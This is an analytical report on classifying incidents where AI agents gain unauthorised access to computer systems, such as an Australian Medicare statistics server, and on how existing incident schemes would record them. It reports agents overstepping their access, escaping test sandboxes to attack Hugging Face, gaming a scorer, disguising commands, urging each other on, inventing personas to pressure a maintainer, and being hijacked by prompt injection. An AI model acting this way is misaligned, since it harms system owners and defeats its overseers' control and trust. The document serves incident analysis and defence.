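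For classifying incidents, it is reasonable to treat a refusal as notice when it concerns permission and the agent then seeks the same material by another route. Looking for the figure in a different publication is not a violation, because the refusal did not cover that publication. By this standard, the repeated blocks at the Medicare site probably gave notice, although the exact wording of the refusals would help to settle this. If they were all error messages about badly formed requests, the argument is much weaker.

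### Whether an agent can know that it lacks permission

Only a person's knowledge counts in law. Perplexity argued that its Assistant was "mere computer software" with no intent apart from the user's directions. That description fits a shopping agent asked to buy something, but it fits the Medicare agent poorly because nobody had directed that agent to run commands on a server. If it had no intent of its own, then nobody intended the access.

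Investigators can establish whether an agent knew, in a practical sense, that it lacked permission without settling whether machines have minds. They can check whether a refusal reached the agent, whether its next steps took account of the refusal, and whether it wrote anything about permission while planning them. The developer could also rerun the task on a copy of the site, changing only the refusal from "you are not allowed to see this" to "this page is temporarily broken". If the agent gives up in one case and persists in the other, it can distinguish a prohibition from a fault, at least well enough to act on the difference. If it persists in both, the wording didn't affect its behaviour, and the developer has found a defect in its training. The agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence, since it may leave out what influenced the next step.

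An agency can decide whether the access was authorised without settling any of this. The museum visitor in the unmarked workshop has no permission to be there, whatever she believes. Australian law also treats authorisation and knowledge separately. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Section 477.1 Criminal Code Act 1995* sets out the elements of one of the more serious computer offences. The prosecution must prove both that the accused caused unauthorised access and that the accused knew it was unauthorised. An agency can therefore record an episode as unauthorised access without deciding what the agent, or anyone at OpenAI, knew at the time.

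### The tests applied to the five Australian systems

| System | What the agents did | Barrier passed? | Stated rule broken? | Would the owner have refused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Statistics Reporting Service | Ran commands, read internal files and wrote files | Yes, unless only a login counts | Probably, if the repeated blocks concerned permission | Yes |
| Victorian Agency for Health Information | Queried its reporting system with an exposed access key | Yes, unless the agency meant the key to be public | No rule reported | Probably, but this depends on its access policies |
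| NSW crime statistics bureau | Used a public map's credentials and received logs and configuration details as well as statistics | No | No rule reported | Yes for the logs and configuration, no for the public statistics |
| NSW Fire History service | Obtained summary statistics that the normal service did not offer | Unclear | Only if the agency had stated the intended use | Probably |
| Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded public statistics, and failed to get past access controls | No | Possibly, by the failed attempts | No for the downloads, yes for the attempts |

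The Medicare access is the only case likely to count as unauthorised under all three tests, though the rule test relies on refusals that neither OpenAI nor the government has published. Access can be unauthorised however easy it was to gain, so Kwon's remark to the committee that the breach was unsophisticated, which Information Age reported, has no bearing on authorisation.

Whether access was unauthorised in the Victorian case depends on whether the key was meant for public use. Finding an exposed key doesn't give someone the right to use it, just as finding a house key under a doormat doesn't give a stranger the right to enter. But some website keys are meant for everyone. The NSW crime map gives every visitor's browser the credentials it needs, so an agent that uses them has passed no barrier. If the Victorian agency had published its key for the same reason, the two cases would be much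 alike. The agency is better placed than OpenAI to say whether it did.

The tests differ most clearly on the NSW crime map. Its system sent operational logs in reply to requests that carried valid credentials. Under the barrier test, this was the bureau's mistake. *hiQ* supports that view by analogy, although the case was about pages that the owner had deliberately made public. Under the consent test, access to the logs was unauthorised because a public crime map has no use for them. The best answer is to treat access to the crime statistics as authorised and access to the logs as unauthorised.

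The fire statistics are harder to place because OpenAI said the model went beyond the service's "intended use", which could describe either a clever query or the evasion of a block. Xinhua's *Australian state reports second OpenAI website breach* (2026) reports that, while officials were still assessing the impact, the NSW Premier's Department announced that a rogue agent had entered the application. The announcement came about a week after the Medicare affair had become national news. In those circumstances, an owner might say it would never have consented to the release of old fire totals, even though it would have given them to any researcher who asked.

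The downloads of Institute of Health and Welfare material would count as authorised under all the tests if the material was public, as OpenAI says it appears to have been. Collecting it through third-party services does not change that unless the agents used those services to get round a block. The failed attempts cannot be unauthorised access because they obtained no access, although a reporting scheme might still cover them.

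The choice of test therefore changes the number of incidents on record. An agency that used the wider barrier test would count the Medicare and Victorian cases, and perhaps the fire service case. If it used the consent test, it would also count the crime map case. If it counted only stolen or misused logins, it would record the Victorian key but leave out the commands on the Medicare server, the most serious of the five cases.

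## Which kinds of agent access belong together

A spy who sends an AI agent to steal personnel files has caused unauthorised access, and so has a company whose research agent gets into a statistics server without anyone intending it. Few people would want to handle the two in the same way. Most cases can be distinguished by whether a person intended the intrusion and whether the agent held some valid permission for the system, such as an account.

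Whether anyone intended the break-in helps to predict what happens next. Someone who intended it will probably use what they took and may try again, while an operator who never wanted it has good reason to help with the repairs. Whether the system's owner gave the agent an account affects who can stop it. The owner can suspend an account it issued, but it has no account to suspend when a stranger's agent came in through a public form.

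| Kind of access | Did a person intend the intrusion? | Did the agent hold valid permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended access during an ordinary task | No | No more than any member of the public |
| Escape from a security test | Somebody asked for hacking, but not of this target | Only for the test systems |
| Deliberate misuse | Yes, the person running the agent | Usually not |
| Hijacked agent | Yes, whoever hid the instructions | Usually, through its operator |
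| Authorised agent that exceeds its permissions | No | Yes, for some of what it could reach |

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sorts cases differently. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, and scores each for how far the agent knowingly overreached and how much it did to hide this. In 25 of them, the agent both knowingly overreached and acted to hide it. The scores can help a developer decide which behaviour to train away, but they are less useful to an agency that has just found an outsider's agent on its server, because the agency can't see the agent's reasoning or instructions. The list also leaves out deliberate misuse, where the agent does what its user wants.

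### Unintended access during an ordinary task

In this kind of case, an agent gains access that the system's owner did not authorise, even though its task does not call for hacking. The Medicare case is the clearest example. Transluce, the lab that found agents probing Australia's health statistics institute, has since found similar behaviour on North American government websites, though those attempts failed.

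On 17 June 2026, two days before the Medicare access, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website that publishes civil rights data about schools. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) identifies one crude hacking attempt among these requests. The agents were apparently trying to find which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of racial harassment, a question from a public Google benchmark. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". The department said it had observed no impact on its services.

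The same researchers found 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June, from agents looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of these requests contained attack code. Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI, although the tactics resembled those of its agents. BNN Bloomberg's *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026) reports that Canada said there was no indication that anyone had compromised its systems.

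The agents seem to have turned to hacking only when easier methods failed. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics in March and tried a more elaborate method each time a simpler one failed. The hacking attempts came in May and June. The researchers thought this progression was consistent with agents learning the behaviour over several training runs, but said it was not proof. If the agents did learn it this way, the intrusions result partly from how the developer rewards its models, and more are likely until it changes those rewards.

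None of the attempts that Transluce found appears to have succeeded, but the public records are incomplete. *Rogue Agents Investigation*, by Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues at the firm Asymmetric Security (2026), reports that agents did get into some staging environments, copies of a website that its builders use for testing. It also reports that some of the agents' methods left records erased or inaccessible. Public evidence therefore cannot rule out that agents reached sensitive data.

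Majid and colleagues suspected that the research tasks were part of an evaluation, and the Google question certainly came from one. That does not make the cases security tests, because a model asked to look up school statistics is not being asked to hack anything, whether the question comes from an evaluation or a real customer.

### Escape from a security test

Developers test how well their models can hack by giving them practice targets. In the second kind of access, an agent in such a test attacks a real system. Three organisations disclosed cases that came to light in July 2026.

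The largest was the break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. The test environment was supposed to have no general internet access, but the agents found a way out. From 10 July they spent several days attacking Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers, gained full control of one and obtained limited private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

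METR sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 of them joined the attack.

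In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had been trying to obtain the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they got them. METR's explanation is more convincing because its investigators read the agents' messages and reasoning, whereas OpenAI's statement was explicitly preliminary. On either account, nobody at OpenAI wanted an attack on Hugging Face. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one described it in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized".

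The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, the earliest in April, Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left them connected.

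The worst case involved a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from the company or reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. Each time, the model eventually recognised that the company was real and carried on. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company the model had not known existed. In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

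The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found an incident in its own testing on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the test's scope in 10 of 122 runs, all within four days. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

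"Escape" is literally accurate only for OpenAI's agents, which broke out of a closed environment. Anthropic's agents used a connection that nobody had meant to leave open, and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Even there, some of the agents' online actions were against the rules. Cai reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that, according to OpenAI, both of its model's actions used the internet in ways the prompt forbade.

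Anthropic argues that its cases were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is reasonable for the research model, but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after identifying the target as real. The distinction matters for deciding what to fix and whom to blame, but much less to the company whose database the agent entered. The three organisations' cases therefore belong in one group.

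### Deliberate misuse

In this kind of access, a person uses an agent to break in. In mid-September 2025, attackers used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that some of the intrusions succeeded and that Anthropic banned the accounts. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

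In a second case, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed an attack in July 2026 in which agents mapped 21 connected government systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days, according to *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, an analysis by the security company Tenable. That was a far greater loss than anything reported from the Australian websites.

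Agents can do nearly all the work in such an attack. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, puts Claude's share of the GTG-1002 operation at 80 to 90%. But a highly autonomous intrusion can still be intended. The group wanted the break-ins, even though Claude carried out most of the steps. "Autonomous" is therefore a poor name for the proposed category, because it would group this campaign with the Medicare case.

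Attackers' use of AI is also well established. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including hacking, fraud and surveillance. Security teams already have procedures for attackers, and those who use AI belong in the same category.

### Hijacked agents

An agent reads web pages, emails and files, and it can mistake text in them for instructions. An attacker can exploit this by hiding a command where the agent will find it, a technique known as prompt injection. Suppose an official's AI assistant has permission to open her department's files. It reads an email containing a hidden instruction to send those files to an outside address, and it does so. This case belongs with deliberate attacks because whoever wrote the email intended the files to be sent, and the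 official, who did not want this, is one of the victims.

The recent security tests complicate this, because the instructions may come from another agent. During the AISI incident, an agent tried to plant malicious instructions where it expected other organisations' AI systems to pick them up. If one of those systems had obeyed, it would have been hijacked by an agent rather than a person.

Something similar happened among the agents that attacked Hugging Face. One of them planned to run code on the company's systems but paused, having reasoned that its instructions did not cover harming real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI uses the exchange to illustrate how agents that trust one another's goals can be manipulated.

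An investigator should therefore trace the instruction back as far as possible. If it came from a person who wanted the intrusion, the incident is an attack. If it came from another agent working on an unrelated task, no person intended the result, and the incident is closer to the Medicare case than to espionage.

### Authorised agents that exceed their permissions

An agent may use a valid account to reach things the account was never meant to cover. In one small example, the Australian gym assistant was working through a genuine customer's booking when it removed a stranger from the waiting list.

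OpenAI describes another case from inside the company, which it found when it replayed earlier agent sessions to test a new monitoring system. An agent noticed that something it had been using was missing. It began exploring other machines under its owner's account, and also tried to enter other employees' machines, "without a good reason". OpenAI rated this as low severity.

The owner's account covered the first group of machines, so entering them was probably not unauthorised access, even though nobody had asked the agent to do so. The colleagues' machines were off limits, but the agent never got into them. A security team could fairly call the whole episode misalignment and still record no unauthorised access.

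It makes sense to group agents that stray from a valid account into a closed part of a system with agents that come in from outside, because in both cases no person chose to gain the access. An employee who looks up records they have no business reading does make that choice, although some of the remedies for employees also work for agents, such as narrower accounts and better logs. Incident reports can record whether the agent had an account, so that the system's owner knows what to change.

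### "Get the data, whatever it takes"

An analyst at a lobbying firm types those words and the name of a ministry into an agent. The agent breaks into the ministry's server and returns the figures. The analyst never mentioned hacking, but it isn't obvious that the intrusion was unintended.

The phrase alone proves little. People who say it to a colleague usually mean working long hours, and if the ministry publishes the figures, there is no reason to read it as an order to break in. But if the analyst knew the figures were secret, had already asked the ministry and been turned down, and then picked an agent with its safety filters removed, it is hard to see what lawful method the analyst could have had in mind.

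A practical test is whether the analyst would have approved the break-in if the agent had first reported that nothing else would work. If so, the case is deliberate misuse, even though nobody explicitly ordered it; if not, it is unintended. Nobody can observe directly what the analyst would have decided, but their other instructions are good evidence, and so is what they did on learning how the agent had obtained the figures.

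Some operators would not have minded their agent gaining unauthorised access. It seems best for an incident record to count their cases as unintended and note the wording of the instruction. Carelessness may well deserve a penalty, but that is a question for the law on fault.

The security tests raise a version of the same problem, because their operators did ask for hacking. ExploitGym prompts models to pursue what OpenAI calls "advanced exploitation", and Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where to look for the hidden information. Experts quoted in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026) drew different conclusions from the Hugging Face case. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said the AI was doing exactly what OpenAI had asked, though in "a nefarious way". Vanessa Teague of the same university thought OpenAI's researchers probably had not intended the attack, and that the AI had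 inferred it from the objectives they set.

Teague's description is the better basis for classification. Access is intended only if the people who set the task meant the agent to hack the system it entered, or at least real systems of that sort. A driving instructor who tells a pupil to practise emergency stops on an empty airfield has not asked for one on a motorway. People who order hacking practice can still be at fault for unintended access, because they know the agent will try to break into something and so have more reason than the analyst to make sure it can't reach anyone else's systems.

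### An attacker who claims an accident

On 16 July, five days before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an unknown attacker using AI agents. The company had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events but couldn't tell which model was involved. It guessed that the attacker had either removed the safeguards from a commercial model or used a model without any. It reported the intrusion to the police.

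Those conclusions were sensible given the evidence, but they were wrong about intent. A victim's logs record what an agent did, but not what anyone told it to do. A real attacker who is caught could use this gap to claim that the agent acted on its own. GTG-1002 had already told a similar lie to get past Claude's safeguards, posing as a security firm carrying out defensive tests, and could easily lie to investigators too.

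An operator who claims the access was accidental should have to support that claim with records. The most useful are the original task, any standing instructions and the full log of the agent's actions. Investigators also need to know what happened to the data and whether the operator came forward before being identified. A second "accident" with the same set-up is much less credible than the first, because by then the operator knows what the agent is likely to do.

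Even an honest operator's records may be unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated from the Hugging Face attack, agents disguised some of the commands they ran, though always on a small scale. Investigators should therefore compare the operator's logs with those of the system the agent entered.

Until investigators establish whether an intrusion was intended, the system's owner should treat it as hostile. Mistaking an attack for an accident could leave a spy with working passwords, while the opposite mistake wastes some effort and may embarrass a company. Investigators will therefore often add the label "unintended" later, and an incident scheme that uses it must allow them to change the entry.

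### A working definition

Unintended agent access occurs when an AI agent gains access to all or part of a computer system without the owner's authorisation and no person meant it to do so. "No person" covers the operator, the developer and anyone else whose instructions reached the agent. A person "meant" the access if they wanted it or knew that the agent would gain it. The definition applies whether or not the agent understood that it lacked permission.

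The definition covers completed intrusions by agents during ordinary tasks and security tests, as well as intrusions by agents that have a valid account but exceed the access it allows. It excludes deliberate misuse. It also excludes hijacking, unless the hidden instructions came from another agent and no person was behind them. The Medicare, Hugging Face and Anthropic cases therefore belong together, while the attacks on Taiwan and those carried out by GTG-1002 are excluded.

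It also leaves out failed attempts, such as the probes of the Education Department and the Canadian archive, and the refused code in the AISI incident. This is a considerable loss because a failed attempt can reveal as much about an agent's behaviour as a successful one, since the only difference may be how well the target was built. A scheme meant to give early warning should record attempts as well, but separately, so that a thousand failed probes are not counted as a thousand intrusions.

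Some harmful behaviour involves no unauthorised access. An agent might delete the wrong files from a folder it was allowed to edit, or slow a public website with too many requests. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant wiki for German software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. If the wiki was open for anyone to edit, a category based on unauthorised access would not cover the incident, even though the wiki's administrators might want someone held responsible.

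## How existing incident schemes would record such access

Agencies record incidents on forms with fixed fields, many of which offer only a short list of values. Those values determine what anyone can count later. The Medicare case belongs in cyber security schemes, which mostly describe what happened to a computer and who attacked it, and also in AI incident schemes, which describe what an AI system did and whom it harmed.

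Adding a field to the form, such as the model's name, resolves some of the difficulties. Others remain because no value on an existing list is correct, so the case needs its own class.

### The Australian severity categories

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) puts each incident it responds to in one of six categories, from C1, the most serious, to C6. The category depends on both the effect on the system, ranked from an unsuccessful attack up to sustained disruption of essential services, and the victim, ranked from members of the public up to national security bodies. The *Australian Cyber Threat Report* (Apostol, 2025) records 1,253 incidents for the 2024–25 financial year.

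The Medicare access would count as an "isolated compromise" of a federal agency, which probably makes it a C3. The agent took mostly statistics and technical files, but the rating is fairly high because the victim is a government body. The same access to a small company's server would fall near the bottom of the scale.

The grid works reasonably well for completed access, because "isolated compromise" implies nothing about motive, but it works badly for failed attempts, because its three lowest grades of effect are all kinds of "malicious attack". It would class the attempts to get past the Institute of Health and Welfare's access controls as unsuccessful malicious attacks, although nobody acted with malice towards the institute. ANAO, Australia's national audit office, noted that over 40% of the incidents that federal agencies reported in 2022–23 were "coordinated, low-level malicious cyberattacks".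 Including agents' probes in a figure like that would distort it, because readers would attribute them to criminals or spies.

A category also does not record the model, its task or its operator. ASD's case files may well include these details, but nobody can recover them from a count of C3 incidents.

ASD depends on what agencies send it, so the agency's own first record also matters. In the same 2024 audit, ANAO found that Services Australia had documented how to handle data spills, malicious code and intrusions, but had no policy for managing cyber security incidents and no timeframe for assessing and escalating them. The agency agreed to all ten recommendations addressed to it. Two years later, OpenAI's email reached the agency as a vulnerability report. Because a vulnerability has no attacker, a record that starts this way can leave out the actor and motive.

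Many incidents never reach ASD. ASD (2026) found that only 35% of federal entities reported at least half of the incidents they observed. A new code would not make agencies report more often, so a low count of AI agent incidents under it would be weak evidence that few had occurred.

### NIST's guidance and the American severity schema

The incident response guide by Nelson and colleagues, which NIST published in 2025, builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Each organisation using the framework sorts incidents by type and ranks them by scope, likely impact and urgency. The framework's examples include data breaches, ransomware and compromised accounts. The guide has no standard form or severity scale.

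An agency that follows the guide could therefore add "unintended agent access" to its own list now. But another agency might call the same thing "third-party automation error", and nobody could then combine their counts. The guide's 2012 edition was more uniform. Its scale for the effect on information had values for a privacy breach, a proprietary breach and a loss of integrity. On the known facts, the Medicare case would not have been a privacy breach, though the source code might have made it a proprietary breach.

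The framework also expects responders to look for an incident's root cause, which in the Medicare case lies partly in OpenAI's records.

The US government adopted a separate Cyber Incident Severity Schema in 2016. Its six levels range from 0, for an inconsequential event, to 5, for an imminent threat to lives, the stability of government or critical services on a wide scale. The level depends on how likely the incident is to affect public health or safety, national security, economic security, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence. An incident unlikely to affect any of these is level 1, and one that may affect them is level 2. At level 3, a demonstrable impact is likely, and the government treats the incident as significant.

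If the Medicare portal had been American, an assessor going by the technical facts would probably have chosen level 1. The agent had read aggregate statistics and configuration files, and had left a test file. But the breach also led to a taskforce, a parliamentary hearing and plans for a regulator, which looks very much like a demonstrable impact on public confidence. Much of that reaction, however, concerned OpenAI's late notice, and nobody scoring the access in June could have known about it.

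The low score would have accurately reflected the damage, but it would have been a poor guide to who needed to know about the incident. PM&C concluded that the incident mattered more for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness than for its immediate effects on cyber security. A severity level also describes only one incident at one victim, whereas OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents by early October. A record of other known victims would have alerted officials to this pattern better than a higher score for the Medicare portal.

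The schema also has a column for the attacker's intended consequence, with entries such as stealing sensitive information, committing a financial crime or causing physical damage. This column would have to be left blank for the Medicare case, because no person intended the intrusion and the agent, insofar as it intended anything, intended to answer a question about skin medicines.

### Coding the case in VERIS

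VERIS is an open vocabulary for describing security incidents, developed at the American telecoms company Verizon, which uses it for an annual report on data breaches. It divides an incident into four parts: who acted, what they did, which asset they affected and which of its security attributes were compromised. It is the most detailed of the cyber schemes and therefore the best test of whether a careful analyst could describe the Medicare case with existing terms.

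The asset is easy to code as a server running a web application. The attributes are nearly as easy. The agent compromised confidentiality by reading internal files and integrity by creating one, and nobody has reported a loss of availability. The coder would have to mark as uncertain whether the model obtained credentials, because OpenAI's email and its later apology conflict on this.

The actor is harder to code. VERIS divides actors into external, internal and partner, and OpenAI was external to Services Australia. The coder must then pick a variety of external actor, such as organised crime, a nation-state, an activist, a competitor or a former employee. Almost all the varieties are people or organisations, and the main exception, "force majeure", covers nature and chance, so it does not fit an AI company's training run. The best entry is probably "other", with OpenAI named in the notes.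 That correctly identifies the organisation running the agent, but a search of the coded fields would not show that an agent was involved.

VERIS can accommodate the motive for such access because it has a "not applicable" value for unintentional actions. Most of the other values, such as financial gain, espionage, ideology and grudges, do not fit. Recording "convenience" because the agent took a shortcut to the data would attribute to OpenAI a motive that the company did not have.

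VERIS fails mainly in classifying the action. It defines hacking as an attempt to "intentionally" access or harm information assets without authorisation by getting round logical security mechanisms. The agent's method fits that definition, but OpenAI had no such intention. "Error" covers things that people do incorrectly or inadvertently, such as sending a file to the wrong address or misconfiguring a server. It might suit whoever left the flaw in the portal, and VERIS allows a coder to record them as a second actor with their own action. But it would be a strange way to describe an agent that tried repeatedly to get past a site's blocks. "Misuse" requires privileges entrusted to the actor, and the agent had only those of an ordinary visitor.

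Most coders would tick "hacking" because the technique matches, and set the motive to "not applicable". A search for that combination would find many cases of unintended agent access without any change to the vocabulary. It would also find human accidents, such as a penetration tester who attacks the wrong company's address. The search would work only if coders agreed to ignore the word "intentionally", which some would reasonably refuse to do.

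VERIS also records how the victim learned of the incident. The closest value for OpenAI's email is disclosure by the actor, for which VERIS gives public bragging and private blackmail as examples. The email was neither, but it did come from the responsible party. If coders used this value, analysts could at least see that the discovery came from outside Services Australia and took nearly three months.

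### The OECD's incidents and hazards

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published definitions for AI policy in 2024. An *AI incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting certain basic rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident.

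These definitions avoid VERIS's problem with intention, because the "use or malfunction" of an AI system covers the agent's behaviour whether or not anyone wanted it. But an incident must involve harm, and the Medicare access caused none that clearly qualifies. Nobody was hurt, the statistics portal was hardly critical infrastructure, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. Services Australia had to spend staff time on repairs, but it is a stretch to call that harm to property. On a literal reading, the access was a hazard, which puts a completed intrusion in the same class as a flaw that nobody has yet exploited.

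The OECD's monitor, which collects AI incidents from the news, has applied the definition more broadly. Its entry for the Hugging Face break-in, *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), treats unauthorised access as "a form of harm to property". By that reasoning, the Medicare case would be an incident too. The explanation is computer-generated and the OECD does not present it as an official view, so it is weak evidence of how a government would apply the definition.

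The same entry attributes the break-in to the AI system's "malfunction and misuse". Misuse normally means a person used the system for a bad purpose, but nobody at OpenAI wanted an attack on Hugging Face. The monitor's entry for the gym booking case, OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), similarly describes the AI as "used and misused". Neither entry separates what the user wanted from what the agent did, so the monitor's text would not help someone looking for cases of unintended access.

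In 2025 the OECD introduced a common reporting framework so that countries could collect comparable information about AI incidents. Unlike the cyber schemes, it has fields for the AI system's name and version, its task and its level of autonomy. For the Medicare case, these would record an unreleased OpenAI model with a high level of autonomy. The options for "task" are broad functions such as forecasting, recognition or content generation, so the question about skin medicines could only go in the free-text description.

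The OECD meant the framework to cover everything from biased hiring software to car crashes, and it has little room for the details of an intrusion. A reader of the report would learn roughly what kind of AI was involved but might not learn whether the site had refused the agent or which protections had failed. VERIS has room for those details but little for describing the AI, so an investigator would need both records to understand the case.

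### The public databases

The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit, already lists the case on its *Services Australia* page as Incident 1707, dated 18 June 2026, the date of the access in American time. The entry lists OpenAI as both developer and deployer. Its harmed parties include Services Australia, the Australian government, the statistics service and "information security", although the last is not a party. The entry identifies the implicated system only as "AI agent systems".

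The entry's title mentions both the unauthorised access and the research task, so a reader quickly understands what happened. Someone sorting thousands of incidents by their fields would learn less, because the listed roles have no place for the company that built or maintained the portal, and "AI agent systems" does not identify the model. The missing model name is hardly the editors' fault, because the model was an unreleased experiment.

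Services Australia also appears in the database as a deployer in a 2023 case, in which a Guardian journalist used an AI-generated copy of his own voice to get into his own welfare account. The journalist intended to gain access, whereas nobody did in the Medicare case. The database records the agency's role in each case, as deployer or harmed party, but these roles do not show whether anyone intended the access.

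MIT's AI Incident Tracker comes closer. It uses a language model to label the database's entries, including by whether the incident was intentional and whether it happened before or after the AI system was deployed. About half of the reported incidents are labelled intentional, and only 2% happened before deployment. The Medicare case should be among that 2%, since OpenAI was still training and testing the model. Its intent label is less predictable, because the agent deliberately worked round the blocks but OpenAI did not want it to, and the label depends on whose intention the language model considers.

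The best fit is a newer catalogue designed for agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. Each record separately notes the agent's part in the event, how the event became known, and whether anyone suffered a real consequence. The "safety failure" class covers events that no adversary triggered. In 87 of its 92 records, somebody suffered a real consequence.

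The catalogue's data end on 5 September, before the Medicare case became public, but under its coding rules the case would clearly be a safety failure in which the agent acted and no adversary supplied a trigger. Reading non-public files on a live government server probably counts as a real consequence, though this is less clear. Other fields record the agent's autonomy and capabilities, how it got in and whether it got past a safeguard. The class is still broader than unintended agent access because it includes accidents such as a coding agent deleting a live database.

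Kumar and colleagues show why a separate class can be useful. They compared their catalogue with InjecAgent, a test of whether agents resist hidden instructions, and found that an attacker triggers all 1,054 of its cases. A developer whose agent passed that test would learn nothing about whether it breaks into systems without an attacker's help. They also warn that their records cover only what people chose to disclose, so the proportions don't measure how often agents fail.

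The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database is much smaller. Mawson (2026), in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, reports that it had recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including cyber intrusions, deleted databases, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. The Medicare access would fit under cyber intrusions. That label describes the result well enough, but it could also describe a spy's use of an agent, unless the database excludes such cases or records intent elsewhere.

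Even people who mainly track cyber attacks have begun to record these cases separately. Hackmageddon, a site that has long published attack statistics, gives them their own timeline, *Rogue AI Agents* (2026), with charts by AI company, agent, technique and means of entry. An ordinary attack timeline would omit the first two headings.

The totals in these collections differ enormously, partly because some editors search harder and partly because they count incidents by different rules. Kumar and colleagues include demonstrations by researchers and combine a whole campaign into one record. Under the AI Incident Database's guide, by contrast, contributors leave the incident number blank for a new qualifying event, so that the editors can create a new incident. The access to several Australian agencies could therefore be one record in one collection and several in another. Neither choice is wrong,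 but differences between the totals mostly reflect the editors' rules.

### Which gaps need a field and which need a class

| What the record loses | Where this happens | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The model and the product built on it | ASD categories, US schema, VERIS | An extra field |
| The agent's task and instructions | The cyber schemes; free text only in the OECD framework | An extra field |
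| The fact that software acted for an outside organisation | VERIS | An extra field, with the operator as actor |
| The absence of a motive | US schema | A "none" value; VERIS already has one |
| The fact that nobody intended the break-in | VERIS, under "hacking" | A new class of action, or a reworded definition |
| The difference between a failed agent probe and a malicious attack | ASD categories | A new class |
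| Other victims of the same agent or model | ASD categories, US schema | An extra field |
| An intrusion that causes none of the listed harms | OECD definitions | A new class of harm |
| The vendor of the accessed system | AI Incident Database | An extra field |
| Whether several intrusions are one incident | The public databases | A shared counting rule |

Half of the ten gaps need only an extra field. VERIS lets users add their own fields without altering the core vocabulary, so an agency could start recording models and tasks immediately. The three gaps that need a new class arise because existing definitions are limited to particular kinds of event. The VERIS definition is limited to intentional access, the lower part of ASD's grid to malicious activity, and the OECD definition to a closed list of harms.

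Rewording would fix some of these problems. ASD could drop "malicious" from its lower grades and record intent separately, and VERIS could drop "intentionally" from its definition of hacking. Both schemes would then describe the agent's actions accurately, but analysts would still need the intent field to tell a training run from a criminal gang. Changing how the agent or its operator is described would not solve the OECD's problem, because reading a settings file is not one of the four listed harms.

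Common data fields for AI incidents were already under discussion before the Medicare access. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) argued that existing AI databases differ so much in structure and detail that researchers struggle to combine their data. McGregor (2026) included common data fields, incident management standards and naming in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, the slides for his talk at a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents in May 2026. His organisation runs the AI Incident Database, so he has practical experience of the problems that inconsistent reports cause.

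A new field is also only useful if somebody can fill it in. Services Australia knew which server the agent had entered, but the model's version, the task and the instructions were in OpenAI's records. Unless the operator supplies these details, the system owner will have to enter "unknown", as Hugging Face would have had to in July, when it could not tell which model had attacked it.

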